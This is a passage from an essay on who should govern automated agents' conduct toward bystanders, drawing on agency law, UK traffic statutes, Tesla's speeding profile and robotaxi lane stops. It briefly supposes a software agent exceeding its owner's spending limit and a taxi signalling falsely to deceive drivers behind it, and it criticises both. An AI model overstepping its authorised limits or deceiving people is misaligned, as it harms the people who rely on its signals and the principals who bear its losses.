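A legal minimum applies to every company, so being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage, and a pedestrian doesn't need to know who made the car. Passengers and pedestrians can also both vote out the lawmakers who set the minimum.

For counterparties, agency law already provides part of this floor. An agent's actual authority covers what the principal told it to do and whatever it can reasonably take that to include. In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the instruction left the choice of carrier open.

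Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. It exists when such a person reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Suppose a café owner tells a supplier that an agent now handles all the café's orders, but privately tells the agent to spend no more than £500 a week. The agent orders £620 of coffee.

| What happens | Must the café owner honour the order? |
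|---|---|
| The agent orders £620 of coffee, about what the café has bought before | Yes, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit |
| The agent orders £60,000 of coffee | Probably not, because no supplier could reasonably believe that one café had approved it |
| A stranger's software claims to buy for the café, and the owner has never mentioned it | No, because the belief doesn't trace back to the owner |

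The supplier's expectation counts here, even though the user never wanted the purchase, because it was reasonable and the user helped create it. This reasoning resembles Scanlon's principle about people who lead others to rely on them.

Agency law fits software imperfectly. AI agents are not agents in the legal sense in most settings, as Cheong and colleagues point out, so a court might reach the same result by treating the software as the owner's tool. Software also has no money. A human agent who spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to cover the extra $50, but when a program overspends, the loss falls on the user, the developer or the supplier.

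Apparent authority does little to protect the driver behind a robotaxi, who has made no deal with anyone. That driver depends on traffic law and the general duty not to injure others through carelessness. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for other people on the road, but only if the driving inconveniences them, so odd behaviour on an empty street doesn't count. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This indirectly covers many surprises, since careful drivers signal in good time and avoid stopping just round a bend, but it doesn't require a car to be predictable where nobody's safety is at stake.

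A legal floor needs enforcement, and Tesla's Mad Max profile shows how weak enforcement can be. Speeding was illegal long before Tesla introduced the profile, yet Tesla still offered it in August 2026, according to 新浪汽车. Police can fine individual drivers, but the setting remains in every other car. Regulators could act against the developer directly by refusing to approve the system, as Sweden has urged the EU to do unless Tesla stops FSD from speeding.

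Law is also poorly suited to small matters. A city can ban stops in a traffic lane, but nobody could write a useful rule for how long a car may hesitate at every kind of junction. A detailed rule can go out of date with the next software update, while a general one, such as a duty to be considerate, leaves developers guessing how a court will interpret it.

### Giving affected people a say

Bystanders know things that developers and lawmakers miss. A blind pedestrian can explain why a car that creeps towards the line is worse than one that stops, and a bus driver knows which stop robotaxis keep blocking. Bystanders also carry burdens they never agreed to, which is a reason to hear them even when they have nothing new to add.

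The least demanding way to involve bystanders is to give them notice, which doesn't require a vote. A car can signal early, and a company can announce changes to how its fleet drives before they take effect.

Complaints take more effort, and most existing channels for them suit people inside the car better than people outside it. Of the 80 reports behind NHTSA's investigation of FSD in December 2025, 62 were complaints from drivers, according to Electrek (2026). Someone cut off by a Tesla may not know that software was steering, let alone which profile was on.

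But outsiders can prompt a regulator to open a review. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that one person sent to the agency with three links to videos. NHTSA received it on 23 September 2026 and opened a review 16 days later, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The review will determine only whether to grant the petition.

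Representation gives road users influence before automated vehicles arrive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to consult organisations that represent road users, as well as industry and road-safety groups, when it prepares its safety principles. The government doesn't have to follow their advice, and a national association may know little about a particular junction in Leeds.

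A bigger difficulty is that giving bystanders a say can turn into giving them a veto. If everyone affected could block a manoeuvre, no car could merge. Residents with time to attend meetings might push robotaxi stops into streets where people are too busy to object. Companies can be bystanders too, and Amazon would use such a power to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out. A right to hear about changes, to object and to get a reasoned answer avoids most of these problems, but it leaves people without a remedy when their objections are rejected.

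### Back to the station

A taxi carrying a late passenger can stop in the traffic lane, which saves 20 seconds, or pull into the free space at the kerb, as the driver behind expects.

| Who decides | What the taxi does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Stops in the lane if the passenger asks | The driver behind pays for the passenger's choice |
| The developer | Follows the fleet's setting, however late the passenger is | The company may prefer quick drop-offs |
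| The law | Pulls in wherever the rules forbid lane stops, as in Portland | The rule may also apply at 3 a.m. on an empty street |
| Affected people | Probably pulls in, or at least signals early | Drivers, cyclists and residents may want different things |

Much of this disagreement disappears if the stop is dangerous, for example because a cyclist is about to pass the taxi's door. A passenger in an ordinary cab has no right to make the driver endanger the cyclist, so even someone who wants users to decide has no reason to let this taxi's passenger do so. A developer that bars harm to third parties would also refuse the stop, the law already forbids it, and the cyclist would object.

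The same answer applies to deception. If the taxi signalled that it was pulling in so that the driver behind would hang back, then stopped in the lane as planned, it would misuse the signal that other people most need to trust. Loyalty to the passenger doesn't excuse this, just as loyalty to a seller doesn't excuse a broker who lies to a buyer.

Suppose the passenger asks the taxi to go round the block twice to finish a phone call. Someone watching from a café would find this puzzling, but on a quiet street it does them no harm, so the user should decide. A developer might refuse because the car is needed elsewhere, but it couldn't claim to be protecting the person in the café. A rule requiring conventional behaviour at all times would forbid harmless requests like this, and people with unusual needs would probably suffer most. For example, a passenger who walks slowly may want the taxi to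 wait in a parking space for several minutes after the door opens.

The ordinary lane stop, which makes a driver behind brake and wait, is harder because the harm is small but real. The passenger is a poor judge of that harm because they get all the benefit, and the company isn't much better because the passenger is its customer. It makes sense for a public authority to decide where taxis may stop, after hearing from people who drive, cycle and live there. The developer can then build that rule into its cars and tell passengers about it before they book. The passenger can choose freely within the rule, for instance by getting out at the kerb a block early and running.

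The taxi should make an exception for emergencies, such as a passenger choking. It should then stop wherever it safely can, and few people stuck behind it would object once they knew why. Being late for a train is not serious enough, so the exception should depend on the kind of need rather than on how urgently the passenger presses the button.

Tesla's profiles could follow the same division. A driver in a hurry could choose more frequent lane changes where the gaps are safe, but no profile would let the car exceed the speed limit.
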